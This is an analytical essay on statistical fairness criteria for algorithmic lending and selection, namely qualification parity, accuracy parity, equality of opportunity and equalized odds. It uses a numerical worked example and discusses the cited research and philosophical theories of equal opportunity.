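Raising the worse-off group usually costs the lender money, at least at first. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) defines the price of fairness as the share of its reward that a decision-maker gives up, in the worst case, to keep the groups' average scores after the decision within a set tolerance of each other. In a single round, this price approaches 100% as the tolerance approaches zero, even for two groups with almost identical score distributions.

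Over many rounds, it can fall to almost nothing because of applicants like those in our middle band, whom Jabbari and Wang call investment candidates. A loan to one of them loses the lender 0.2 on average, but the applicant is more likely to repay than to default, so their score tends to rise. A lender that keeps accepting such people eventually has many reliable customers, whose repayments make up for the early losses. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, investing in this way reduced the gap and earned more in total than maximising each round's reward.

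The theorems behind this need strong assumptions. If scores change after every loan, investment candidates must have only a tiny chance of defaulting, but 40% of our middle band default. Scores also have a maximum, and the groups converge partly because their members accumulate there. The theorems also give no way to help people whose scores would fall and who would lose the lender money if they got a loan. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for them, and applicants like these kept the gap at 0.42 in the lending simulations.

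### A gap the lender inherits or one it sustains

On one view, unequal qualification is not an injustice by the lender, because the lender inherits it. The gap of 0.21 existed before anyone applied, and its causes may lie in schooling, wages or family wealth. Our lender treats the two groups identically within each credit band. Blaming it for the gap would mean holding one firm responsible for what other people and institutions did, and would give it no guidance if none of its available policies can change the gap. On this view, qualification parity measures background injustice, which governments are better placed than banks to address.

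The other answer is that past decisions partly determine current qualification rates. Raab and Liu (2021) show in *Unintended Selection* that a lender can maintain a gap in these rates even between groups that differ only in where they started. In their model, people copy whatever seems to work for others, but only within their own group. If being qualified is advantageous, more people in both groups become qualified. The lender responds by lowering its cut-off, which makes it easier to get a loan without being qualified and so reduces the advantage of being qualified.

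The process stops when being qualified and being unqualified are equally rewarding, which depends only on the average qualification rate in the whole population. If two groups of equal size balance at an average of 0.5, they can stay at 0.5 each, or at 0.7 and 0.3. In the second case the gap never closes, even though the lender ignores group membership and satisfies equalized odds. Raab and Liu find that small adjustments to each group's cut-off would close the gap, and they attribute its persistence to the lender's policy. The weak point, as they acknowledge, is that the groups are completely isolated from each other. They expect that even a little copying between groups would end the disparity.

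A lender also determines how much rejected people must improve to get a loan. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, describe equal improvability, a criterion under which rejected people in every group should have the same chance of being accepted after a limited amount of effort. If that effort is enough to move up one credit band, 300 of the 500 people our lender rejects in group 1 could get a loan next time, compared with 300 of the 800 it rejects in group 0. The lender chose the cut-off, although it did not create the difference in starting points. Jabbari and Wang go further, presenting their own requirement as a form of restorative justice in which the decision-maker has to invest in the group with the lower average score.

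Both answers can be right about different parts of the same gap. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) offers a way to separate these parts. Its criterion, qualification gain parity, compares how much each group's average qualification changes while the policy is in force. The paper divides the difference in gains into the direct effect of the decisions, a delayed effect through the situations that earlier decisions lead to, and the difference that would have arisen if the lender had rejected everyone.

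In our example, with the leg-up probabilities, group 1's rate rises by 0.020 in one round and group 0's by 0.092, so the total change favours group 0. If the lender had rejected everyone, group 1's rate would have fallen by 0.035 and group 0's would have risen by 0.070. The lender's decisions therefore add 0.055 to group 1's rate but only 0.022 to group 0's. They favour group 1, which was already ahead, by 0.033, the same amount that the lender's acceptances added to the gap.

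This happens even though the lender satisfies benefit fairness, which means that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. Lear and Zhang point out that benefit fairness removes the direct effect only if the groups are similarly distributed, and our groups are distributed differently across the credit bands.

If both groups gain equally, the original gap of 0.21 never closes. Lear and Zhang therefore add a version that also counts the starting difference, by imagining an earlier round in which the groups were alike. Someone who thinks the lender merely inherits the gap has reason to prefer the version that counts only gains, under which the lender is responsible only for changes that occur while its policy is in force. If some of those changes would have happened without the policy, even that is too much, and the lender is responsible only for the policy's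 direct and delayed effects.

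## Accuracy parity: equal shares of correct decisions

Accuracy depends on both the label and the decision, so a lender can change how close it comes to accuracy parity in a single round by changing its decisions. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) call this criterion "overall accuracy equality" in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*.

Berk and colleagues write about courts and parole boards, and they use "positive" in the opposite sense from the lender. They call a failure, such as an arrest for a violent crime, a "positive" because failures are the reason for assessing risk. Their true positive therefore corresponds to an unqualified applicant whom the lender refuses. The reversal doesn't affect accuracy parity, which adds true positives and true negatives together.

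They have reservations about adding correct decisions about successes to correct decisions about failures. The criterion gives both equal weight, but in many settings identifying a future failure is not worth as much as identifying a future success, or is worth more. They also say that few people use the criterion, because it does not separate accuracy about successes from accuracy about failures.

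### How the errors cancel

The lender is right when it accepts a qualified applicant or rejects an unqualified one. The first kind of decision makes up a share q × TPR of the group and the second a share (1 − q) × TNR, so

accuracy = q × TPR + (1 − q) × TNR.

For the two groups of applicants this gives

group 1: 0.67 × 0.672 + 0.33 × 0.848 = 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73,

group 0: 0.46 × 0.391 + 0.54 × 0.963 = 0.18 + 0.52 = 0.70.

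The two groups receive similar shares of correct decisions, but the mix of loans and refusals is very different. In group 1, most of the correct decisions (450 of 730) are loans that people repay, while in group 0 nearly three quarters (520 of 700) are refusals. As a share of all decisions, correct loans are 0.27 higher in group 1 and correct refusals are 0.24 higher in group 0, so the groups' accuracy differs by only 0.03.

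The errors also differ between the groups. The lender wrongly refuses 220 people in group 1 and wrongly accepts 50, or 4.4 wrong refusals for each wrong acceptance. In group 0 it wrongly refuses 280 and wrongly accepts 20, a ratio of 14. The lender is therefore far from meeting Berk and colleagues' separate criterion of treatment equality, which requires this ratio to be the same in every group.

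The cancelling can be much more extreme. If 60% of one group and 40% of another are qualified, a lender that accepts everyone in the first group and no one in the second is right 60% of the time in both, so it satisfies accuracy parity exactly. A lender that tosses a fair coin for each applicant also passes, with an accuracy of 50% in every group.

In their 2021 draft, Blandin and Kash translate the criterion in a way that prevents cancelling. They require the groups to have equal shares of correct acceptances and, separately, equal shares of correct refusals. Our lender would fail both parts, by 0.27 and 0.24. A lender that never made a mistake would also fail both, because its share of correct acceptances in each group would equal that group's qualification rate, and the two rates differ. Under ordinary accuracy parity, a perfect lender passes with 1.00 in both groups.

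### Whose benefit is a correct refusal?

Under accuracy parity, every correct decision, even a refusal, counts as a benefit to the applicant. The table compares this measure of benefit with the lender's reward and with two guesses at what applicants might care about.

| Outcome | Lender's reward | Accuracy | Applicant who just wants the loan | Applicant harmed by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
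| Loan, default | −0.8 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Refusal, would have repaid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal, would have defaulted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between groups | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The first two gaps are equal by coincidence. The other two are much larger, even allowing for the last column's wider range of −1 to 1. Group 1 has a sizeable advantage under both versions of the applicant's interest. Accuracy parity does not register this advantage because it counts group 0's 520 correct refusals in that group's favour.

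Many researchers compare groups by the decision-maker's utility, such as accuracy. Blandin and Kash (2024) object that this is a mistake when the decision-maker and the groups want different things. They think that a measure of group fairness in sentencing, for instance, should use the defendants' objectives, which conflict with the judge's. If our two tables described bail decisions, with acceptance meaning release, the court would detain 800 of the 1,000 people in group 0, and accuracy parity would count 520 of those detentions as benefits to the group.

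Others have made similar objections. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) treats classification as a way of handing out a good and argues that questions about fairness should therefore be about who benefits. Gupta and colleagues likewise judge a policy by the utilities its decisions bring people rather than by how well it predicts.

### Three replies

One reply is that wrong acceptances can hurt the people accepted. Blandin and Kash say in the 2021 draft that a loan has negative welfare for an applicant who is likely to default. This is a good reason to score a default below a refusal, but not to score a correct refusal above a wrong one. The gap in the last column of the table, which includes the harm of default, is still 0.24.

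We can relate harm to accuracy by comparing each decision with its alternative. Suppose that getting a loan, rather than being refused, leaves a person who repays 1 unit better off and a person who defaults 1 unit worse off. Each correct decision, whether to lend or refuse, then leaves the applicant 1 unit better off than the alternative would have, and each wrong decision leaves them 1 unit worse off. The average difference is therefore 2 × accuracy − 1. On this reading, accuracy parity means that the lender chooses the better option for applicants equally often in each group.

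Accuracy parity seems a reasonable requirement for a lender, but it assumes that the stakes are equal on both sides and that the label shows what is good for the applicant. The second assumption usually fails for bail, since a defendant who would reoffend does not generally want to be in jail.

A different reply is that people are owed a correct judgement, whatever its consequences. In *The invisible power of fairness*, Beretta, Santangelo and colleagues (2019) interpret most group criteria as expressing the idea that everyone should have the same chance of being correctly classified. They connect this idea with a competitive view of democracy, in which people start with equal opportunities to assert themselves.

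Accuracy parity does not give individuals equal chances of a correct judgement. A qualified applicant gets the right decision with probability 0.67 in group 1 and 0.39 in group 0. For an unqualified applicant, the probability is 0.85 in group 1 and 0.96 in group 0. The two groups' chances are nearly equal only for someone who doesn't know whether they are qualified. When Beretta and colleagues explain accuracy parity in words, they describe equal chances for low-risk people and, separately, for high-risk people, which is equalized odds. A right to be judged correctly supports equalized odds better than it supports accuracy parity.

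The value of a correct judgement also depends on the label. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, points out that accuracy is always relative to a chosen output. A hiring model that accurately predicts how closely candidates resemble current employees can still poorly predict who would be good at the job, which is what the employer wants to know.

The third reply is that in some tasks both sides want the same answer. For example, neither the police nor an innocent person wants police software to mistake that person for a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software British police used to search for faces in the Police National Database. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that, among people who are not in the set of images searched, the false positive identification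 rates are 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

A news story in the AI Incident Database reports that the figures come from a lower setting of the software, and that the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the tested version dates from 2020 and the company has updated it several times since.

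Here a difference in accuracy is clearly a difference in how well the system serves people, but subtracting one accuracy from another can make a large difference look small. Among people who should not match anyone, the software was right 99.96% of the time for white people and 96% of the time for Asian people. That gap of 0.04 is within a tolerance of 0.05, although Asian people were a hundred times as likely to be falsely matched. When errors are rare, the ratio of the error rates is more informative than the gap in accuracy.

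The shared interest does not extend to people whom the police are looking for. The laboratory also studied a live facial recognition system that Essex police used. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Black men were the most likely to be correctly matched and white men the least, though the effect was not statistically significant. A correct match can lead to arrest, so a higher rate of correct matches hardly benefits the people matched.

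### Passing without trying

In the lending simulation of Valdrighi and colleagues, an algorithm that optimized only its own reward had an average accuracy gap of 0.04, within their tolerance of 0.05. They attribute the small gap to the lender's interest and the applicants' utility being aligned, since both are higher when the decision matches the label (A = Y). A lender that could see the label would make the most money by lending to exactly the applicants who would repay, and its accuracy would be 1 in both groups.

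Real lenders have to work with probabilities, and then the alignment is exact only when c = 0.5. In that case each applicant's accuracy score is

(1 − Y) + 2R.

The lender cannot change the first part, so maximising its reward also maximises its accuracy. But with c = 0.8, the two goals conflict over anyone whose chance of repaying is between 0.5 and 0.8. Our lender refuses the middle band, where 60% would repay. Accepting this band would raise accuracy to 0.79 in group 1 and 0.76 in group 0, but reduce the lender's expected reward by 60 in each group.

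Perfect alignment makes accuracy as high as possible in each group, but not necessarily equal across groups. If we average the expression above over each group, the accuracy gap is twice the reward gap minus the gap in qualification rates, and this difference need not be zero. The accuracy gap also depends on how predictable each group is. In the school admission model, the reward-seeking algorithm had a gap of 0.06, which fell to 0.03 when the researchers added students' scores on three related exams. They say these scores made it possible to predict correctly who would pass, regardless of group.

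The same algorithm had an accuracy gap of 0.09 in the bail model, where c = 0.9 and releasing someone is worthwhile only if the chance that they will not reoffend is above 90%. With a threshold this high, a decision-maker detains almost everyone. Its decisions are then correct for nearly all the people who would reoffend and few others, so its accuracy in each group approaches 1 − q. The accuracy gap therefore approaches the qualification gap, which was 0.13 in that model.

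A lender may satisfy accuracy parity without trying to be fair, if it seeks only profit and the two groups are about equally easy to predict.

### When one error is worse than another

The other weakness, which Berk and colleagues raised, is that accuracy parity counts every error the same. This can be misleading, as it is in their own data. They forecast whether people at a preliminary court hearing would be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months, using records of 13,396 Black and 6,604 white people. About 11% of the Black group and 6% of the white group were arrested for such a crime.

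The reported error rates imply that the forecasts were right for about 73% of Black people and 93% of white people. Predicting that no one would be arrested for violence would have been right for 89% of Black people and 94% of white people. This rule is more accurate for both groups and cuts the accuracy gap from 19 to 5 percentage points, but it would miss everyone who was arrested for violence.

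Blandin and Kash found a similar reversal on the German credit data in their 2021 draft. Two support vector machines, a common type of classifier, were more accurate than two decision trees, but the trees' errors cost less in total because the dataset assigns different costs to different errors. The trees led to fewer defaults and spread them more evenly between men and women.

Giving the errors different weights fixes this problem. If a wrong refusal has weight a and a wrong acceptance has weight b, the average weighted error is 0.22a + 0.05b in group 1 and 0.28a + 0.02b in group 0.

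| Cost of a wrong refusal (a) | Cost of a wrong acceptance (b) | Group 1 | Group 0 | Better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | Group 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | Neither |
| 1 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.36 | Group 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.14 | Group 1 |

The lender's decisions are the same in every row. The second row treats missing a failure as twice as bad as a false alarm, a ratio Berk and colleagues give as an example, and the gap disappears. The third row uses the lender's stakes of 0.2 and 0.8. By that measure group 0 is better off, although the lender accepts only 39% of its qualified members. The last row is closer to how an applicant who can repay would see the decisions.

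Whoever chooses the weights can therefore decide which group appears to be at a disadvantage. The choice may also be made without anyone noticing. Berk and colleagues tuned their forecasts so that a prediction of no violent arrest would be about equally reliable for both groups, at 93% and 94%. The resulting forecasts produced about 4.2 false alarms for every missed violent arrest among Black people, but about 3.1 missed arrests for every false alarm among white people.

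Berk and colleagues consider such trade-offs matters of values and law, and leave them to the political process. The weights could also vary from person to person, but Fadina and Schmidt warn that this would require more data and more assumptions about how to learn what people value. Blandin and Kash expect practitioners to disagree about the right measure of welfare, but they think explicit utilities at least show where they disagree.

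## Equality of opportunity: equal acceptance of the qualified

Under accuracy parity, group 0's correct refusals made up for its missing loans. Equality of opportunity prevents this by leaving unqualified people out and comparing only the true positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it as a weaker version of equalized odds. A policy satisfies equalized odds if, once we know whether a person is qualified, their group tells us nothing more about the decision:

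P(A = 1 | Y = y, Z = 0) = P(A = 1 | Y = y, Z = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Equality of opportunity keeps the equalized odds condition for y = 1 and drops the one for y = 0. It requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Our lender fails equality of opportunity, so it also fails equalized odds.

Hardt and colleagues wanted to replace demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, and may do so unintentionally if it has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect decisions whenever qualification rates differ. A lender that accepted exactly the 670 qualified people in group 1 and the 460 in group 0 would have an acceptance gap of 0.21, but a true positive rate of 1 in both groups.

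### Adjusting a finished policy

The method adjusts the original system's output separately for each group, without changing the system itself. If we have only our lender's yes or no for each applicant, an adjustment consists of four probabilities: the chance of a loan after a yes and after a no, in each group. The error rates and the expected cost are linear in these probabilities, so finding the fair adjustment with the lowest expected cost is a linear programme, which computers solve easily.

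For instance, we could keep every approval and randomly approve 46% of the group 0 applicants who were refused. This raises group 0's true positive rate to 0.672, but it takes 368 extra loans, of which only 129 go to people who would repay. If we can also see applicants' credit bands, we can reach the same number of qualified people with 215 extra loans in the middle band. A score contains more information than a yes-or-no decision, so adjusting the score usually requires fewer extra loans.

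With a fine-grained score, equality of opportunity needs only one cut-off per group, set where the true positive rates match. Our three bands are too coarse for this, so the lender has to hold a lottery within one of them. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the false positive rates have to match too. As a group's cut-off falls, its true positive and false positive rates both rise, and plotting one against the other gives the group's ROC curve. Single cut-offs satisfy equalized odds only where the groups' curves meet, which may be only at the ends, where the lender refuses or accepts everyone.

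Hardt and colleagues get round this by choosing at random between two cut-offs, which can reach any point on the straight line between the two cut-offs' true and false positive rates. In our example, the lender could accept 403 of the 500 people in group 1's high band, everyone in group 0's high band, and 115 of the 300 in group 0's middle band. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 0.541 and a false positive rate of 0.122. However, the lender would turn away 97 people in group 1 who have a 90% chance of repaying, while lending to 115 in group 0 who have a 60% chance.

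### The same statistics from different causes

The test and the adjustment both depend only on the joint statistics of group, label and decision (or score). Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". An auditor can apply them without knowing the scoring formula, but cannot use them to tell why a gap exists.

To prove this, the paper constructs two cases. In one, repayment depends on group membership, and an applicant's financial record reflects whether they will repay. The most accurate score combines the record with the group, or with a stand-in such as the languages spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, and the groups differ in wealth. The most accurate score is then wealth itself, which doesn't look like direct discrimination.

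With suitably chosen numbers, label, group and score have the same joint distribution in both cases. Any oblivious test therefore gives the same result for both scores, and both fail equalized odds. Correcting this means ignoring group membership in the profiling case but shifting scores in favour of the poorer group in the wealth case. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfairness, and they do not treat a pass as proof of fairness.

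### A case study with credit scores from 2003

Their case study used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for people recorded as Asian, white, Hispanic or black. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the next 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender broke even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so its c was 0.82, close to our lender's 0.8. The table shows the hypothetical lender's profit under each constraint.

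| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With no fairness constraint, or with a single cut-off for all groups, black people who would not default found it much harder to get loans than other non-defaulters. Demographic parity reversed this difference. Equality of opportunity removed it and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

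Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equality of opportunity because the scores predicted default better for white people than for the other groups. The lender could not use that extra accuracy under equalized odds, since it had to separate defaulters from non-defaulters no better in any group than in the one where the scores worked worst. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

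These percentages cannot be used to estimate what a lender would lose today, because the data are old and Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account. They chose this measure because it made the differences between the criteria easier to see. At a score of 620, then a common cut-off for the best loan rates, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%.

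### Unqualified applicants

Our lender accepts 50 of the 330 unqualified applicants in group 1 (15%) and 20 of the 540 in group 0 (4%). Equality of opportunity sets no limit on this difference, so a lender could accept every unqualified applicant in one group and none in the other and still satisfy the criterion.

Correcting the gap in acceptance rates among the qualified can create a new one among the unqualified. If our lender makes the 215 extra loans in group 0's middle band, it accepts about 106 of that group's unqualified people (20%), which is now a higher share than in group 1. Whether this favours group 0 or harms it depends on what a default does to the borrower.

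Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, argues that in lending we should worry most about people who receive loans they cannot repay. The argument starts from the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Buijsman infers that we should focus on the kind of decision that most affects people's welfare, which in lending is approving a loan the borrower cannot repay. In one mortgage study that Buijsman cites, a fairness correction raised approvals for black applicants by 165% but raised the overall false positive rate by 362%. The study did not report how many of the new black borrowers would default, so net harm to them is plausible but unproven.

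In lending, Buijsman therefore leans towards equal false positive rates. When an algorithm diagnoses lung cancer, a missed case is probably worse for the patient than a false alarm, as long as doctors confirm the diagnosis before treatment. The same reasoning then supports equal true positive rates, and so equality of opportunity.

### Rejecting everyone

A policy that rejects everyone has a true positive rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies equality of opportunity, and it also satisfies equalized odds. Policies that accept everyone or choose by lottery satisfy both criteria too. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge these trivial solutions and look for the fair policy with the lowest loss, expecting decision-makers to avoid bad policies out of self-interest.

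That interest does not prevent a policy from rejecting everyone when doing so is also the most profitable choice. In the bail model of Valdrighi and colleagues, where c = 0.9, a learning algorithm called FOCOPS granted nobody bail. It kept its 1,000 starting units, which gave it the highest reward of the seven algorithms, and its gap was zero. Valdrighi and colleagues say that such a policy might not be ethical.

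The objection applies to demographic parity as well, since rejecting everyone also satisfies it.

### The ideal with the same name

Political philosophers use "equality of opportunity" for several ideals. The narrowest that bears on selection is "careers open to talents", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes as an open competition that the best-qualified candidate wins. This ideal rules out nepotism and direct discrimination but does not take into account how candidates became qualified.

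Our lender arguably meets the ideal of careers open to talents already. It considers only the chance of repayment and uses the same cut-off for everyone, yet its true positive rates differ by 0.28 between the groups. The gap arises because more of group 0's qualified members are in the middle and low bands, where the lender cannot tell them from people who would default. If the lender closed the gap by refusing 209 people in group 1's high band, it would satisfy the statistical criterion but violate the ideal, because it would refuse people in one group while accepting equally promising people in the other.

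Rawls's *fair equality of opportunity* also requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social class. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) sums this up as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects". The requirement covers schooling and upbringing, which come long before any application. Buijsman points out that it is therefore much broader than the statistical criterion of the same name.

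Luck egalitarians go further and object to any disadvantage that comes from unchosen circumstances. The economist John Roemer observed that circumstances also affect how much effort people make, so he compared each person's effort with that of others in the same circumstances. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with years of education. Of the two women, Alice has five years and Anna three. Of the two men, Ben has seven and Bob five. If education is the measure of effort, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects under Rawls's view. Under Roemer's, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their own sex.

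We can apply Roemer's rule to our lender by treating the credit band as a measure of effort. The top half of group 1 is its high band, and the top half of group 0 is its high and middle bands together. A lender that accepts the top half of group 1 would also have to accept the top half of group 0, including 300 people it now refuses. If people at the same rank in each group have equal chances of acceptance, the two groups have equal acceptance rates, so on this reading Roemer's rule leads to demographic parity.

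### What each criterion has to assume

Heidari and colleagues use these theories to find the moral assumption behind each statistical criterion. They write a for the utility a person actually gets from a decision and d for the utility the person should get based only on things they are accountable for. The difference, u = a − d, is the person's undeserved gain or loss. Their version of Rawls's view requires u to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same d. Their luck egalitarian version instead compares people with the same rank for d within their own group.

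Let a be the decision (1 for acceptance) and d the label. A qualified person has u = 0 if accepted and −1 if refused, while an unqualified person has u = 1 if accepted and 0 if refused. For u to have the same distribution across groups, qualified people must have the same chance of acceptance in every group, and so must unqualified people. This criterion is called equalized odds. Other choices of a and d give other criteria.

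| Criterion | Utility received (a) | Utility deserved (d) | Theory | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Acceptance | The label | Rawls | People with the same label are equally accountable for it |
| Demographic parity | Acceptance | The same for all | Rawls | Everyone deserves the same |
| Accuracy parity | The error | The same for all | Rawls | An error counts the same whether it helps or harms the person |
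| Predictive value parity | The label | The prediction | Luck egalitarian | People are accountable for their predicted risk, and the label measures what they gain |

Predictive value parity extends predictive parity to people predicted to be unqualified. Heidari and colleagues justify holding people accountable for a prediction by comparing it to drink-driving law, which punishes equally risky drivers alike even though only some of them crash.

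Equality of opportunity is not in the table. Heidari and colleagues note only that it is weaker than equalized odds. Deriving it would require applying Rawls's condition only to people with d = 1, but the condition is meant to hold at every level of d. Leaving out the unqualified therefore needs a separate justification, such as the view that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan.

The mapping also leaves room for disagreement about which criterion is closest to Rawls. Buijsman argues for demographic parity, possibly among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, reasoning that talent is equally distributed and so truly equal opportunities would produce equal results. Heidari and colleagues derive equalized odds from Rawls by letting the label stand for talent and effort. The dispute is about whether differences in labels reflect differences that people should be held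 responsible for.

### Labels that carry past injustice

Rawls's condition, as Heidari and colleagues formalise it, works only if d does not depend on people's circumstances. They warn that labels often do, because a label at best describes the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have shaped. If it has, conditioning on Y means treating the results of that injustice as a fair starting point.

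One way a label can carry injustice is by recording biased decisions. If an employer trains a system on its past hiring decisions, for example, Y = 1 means that a manager chose the person. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) contrasts such labels with loan repayment, where it is realistic to assume that the record itself contains no discrimination. Hardt and colleagues advise users to choose reliable target variables.

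Even an accurate label can record the effects of unequal chances, which better measurement does not correct. Suppose that with equal schooling and family wealth, 670 people in group 0 would have been able to repay, as in group 1. Then 210 people now labeled unqualified would have been qualified. If we add them to the 460 already labeled qualified, the lender's true positive rate for group 0 falls from 0.39 to between 0.27 and 0.30, depending on how many of the 210 already have loans. The gap with group 1 rises from 0.28 to between 0.37 and 0.40.

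If the lender makes the 215 extra loans, it satisfies equality of opportunity. The official gap is then zero, but the gap that includes the 210 is still between 0.05 and 0.21. A lender with perfect foresight would also have an official gap of zero, and would refuse all 210. Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage of the criterion that perfect prediction always satisfies it, but on this objection that is the criterion's main defect.

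The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an extreme case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A society recruits its prestigious warriors only from wealthy families, then opens the competition to everyone and selects on physical strength. The poor are too undernourished to be strong, so the warriors still all come from wealthy families. If Y = 1 means being strong enough, no poor person is qualified and the true positive rate for the poor is zero divided by zero. Equality of opportunity therefore cannot be tested in this society, even though the society clearly fails the philosophical ideal.

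*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) makes the same criticism of formal equality in general. Giving the same treatment to people who share a relevant characteristic tends to reproduce existing injustice if injustice determined who has that characteristic.

### What the decision-maker answers for

The lender can again argue, as it did against qualification parity, that it is responsible for how it treats qualified people and not for how they became qualified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between equality of opportunity as a constraint on those who select people and as an ideal for a whole society. Statistical tests of a single policy fit the constraint more naturally. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) observes, by the time a system makes its decision it is normally too late to give people the chance to develop qualifications.

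The reply is fairly convincing for loans. Someone who would have been able to repay with a better upbringing may still default, and the loan could leave them worse off.

The lender refuses 280 of the 460 qualified people in group 0 because it cannot identify them from their scores. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria shift the burden of this uncertainty from the applicants to the lender, which can reduce the uncertainty by collecting better data. Without such a constraint, a profit-seeking lender may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group.

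The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Matthew Clayton the view that a university may properly select the best-qualified applicants only if all of them had relevantly equal opportunities to become qualified. Past lending can also help sustain a gap in qualification rates, as Raab and Liu's model showed. When it does, the lender is partly responsible for who is qualified now.

This defence is weakest for schools and universities, because the places they offer are opportunities to become qualified. A student who is admitted gains an advantage in the next competition, so each decision affects the labels that later selectors will use. Buijsman would apply Rawls's fair equality of opportunity only to access to positions in society, mainly in education and hiring, and would accept some loss of accuracy there to bring acceptance rates closer together.

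## When the three criteria agree and when they conflict

A university that gives up some accuracy to bring acceptance rates closer together needs to know which criteria it can still meet at the same time. No decision in the current round affects qualification parity, but the size of the qualification gap helps determine whether a policy can meet both accuracy parity and equality of opportunity.

### Four relations

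If every decision is correct, each group has a true positive rate and an accuracy of 1, so equality of opportunity and accuracy parity both hold, whatever the groups' qualification rates are. For our applicants, the qualification gap would still be 0.21.

Real lenders make mistakes. A group's accuracy is q × TPR + (1 − q) × TNR, so if two groups have the same qualification rate q, their accuracy differs by

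q(TPR1 − TPR0) + (1 − q)(TNR1 − TNR0).

Equalized odds makes both brackets zero, so accuracy parity follows. Suppose 60% of each group are qualified, and the lender accepts 80% of the qualified and rejects 70% of the unqualified in both groups. Its decisions are then correct for 48% + 28% = 76% of each group.

Equality of opportunity makes only the first bracket zero. If the lender still accepts 80% of qualified applicants in both groups but rejects 90% of unqualified applicants in group 1 and 50% in group 0, its accuracy is 84% in group 1 and 68% in group 0. So a policy can satisfy equality of opportunity without accuracy parity even when the groups are equally qualified.

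When qualification rates differ, equalized odds no longer guarantees accuracy parity. With the same TPR and TNR in both groups, the accuracy gap is

[q1 × TPR + (1 − q1)TNR] − [q0 × TPR + (1 − q0)TNR] = (q1 − q0)(TPR − TNR).

Since q1 − q0 is not zero, the gap disappears only if TPR = TNR, meaning the lender recognises people who would repay as accurately as people who would default. The lottery that gave our lender equalized odds had a true positive rate of 0.541 and a true negative rate of 0.878, so its accuracy gap is 0.21 × (0.541 − 0.878) = −0.07. The lender's original policy passed accuracy parity at a tolerance of 0.05 but failed equalized odds, whereas the corrected policy satisfies equalized odds but fails accuracy parity at the same tolerance.

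This constrains the lender's errors, and an imperfect policy can satisfy it. Suppose the lender accepts everyone in group 1's high band and 84 people in its middle band, and accepts 185 people in group 0's high band and 296 in its middle band. The true positive rate, true negative rate and accuracy are then all about 0.747 in both groups, so equalized odds and accuracy parity both hold even though about a quarter of the decisions are wrong.

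Demographic parity is much harder to combine with equalized odds. By the same subtraction, the gap in acceptance rates is (q1 − q0)(TPR − FPR), where FPR is the share of unqualified people accepted. For the gap to be zero, the lender must accept qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, for example by drawing lots.

The last relation concerns equality of opportunity without equalized odds, where the true negative rates may differ. If the groups share a true positive rate, setting their accuracies equal gives

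TNR0 = [(1 − q1)TNR1 + (q1 − q0)TPR] / (1 − q0).

The weights (1 − q1) and (q1 − q0) sum to 1 − q0, so the less qualified group's true negative rate must be a weighted average of the other group's true negative rate and the shared true positive rate. Divided by 1 − q0, the weights for our groups are 0.61 and 0.39.

Our lender had two ways of reaching equality of opportunity, and they give very different results. If it accepts 215 more people in group 0's middle band, the shared true positive rate is 0.672 and group 1's true negative rate stays at 0.848. Group 0's true negative rate would have to be 0.780 for accuracy to be equal. It is 0.804, which leaves an accuracy gap of only −0.01, so the lender passes both criteria at a tolerance of 0.05. To reach exact accuracy parity, the lender would have to make 13 more loans to unqualified people in group 0 and no more to qualified ones, which would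 make its decisions about that group less accurate.

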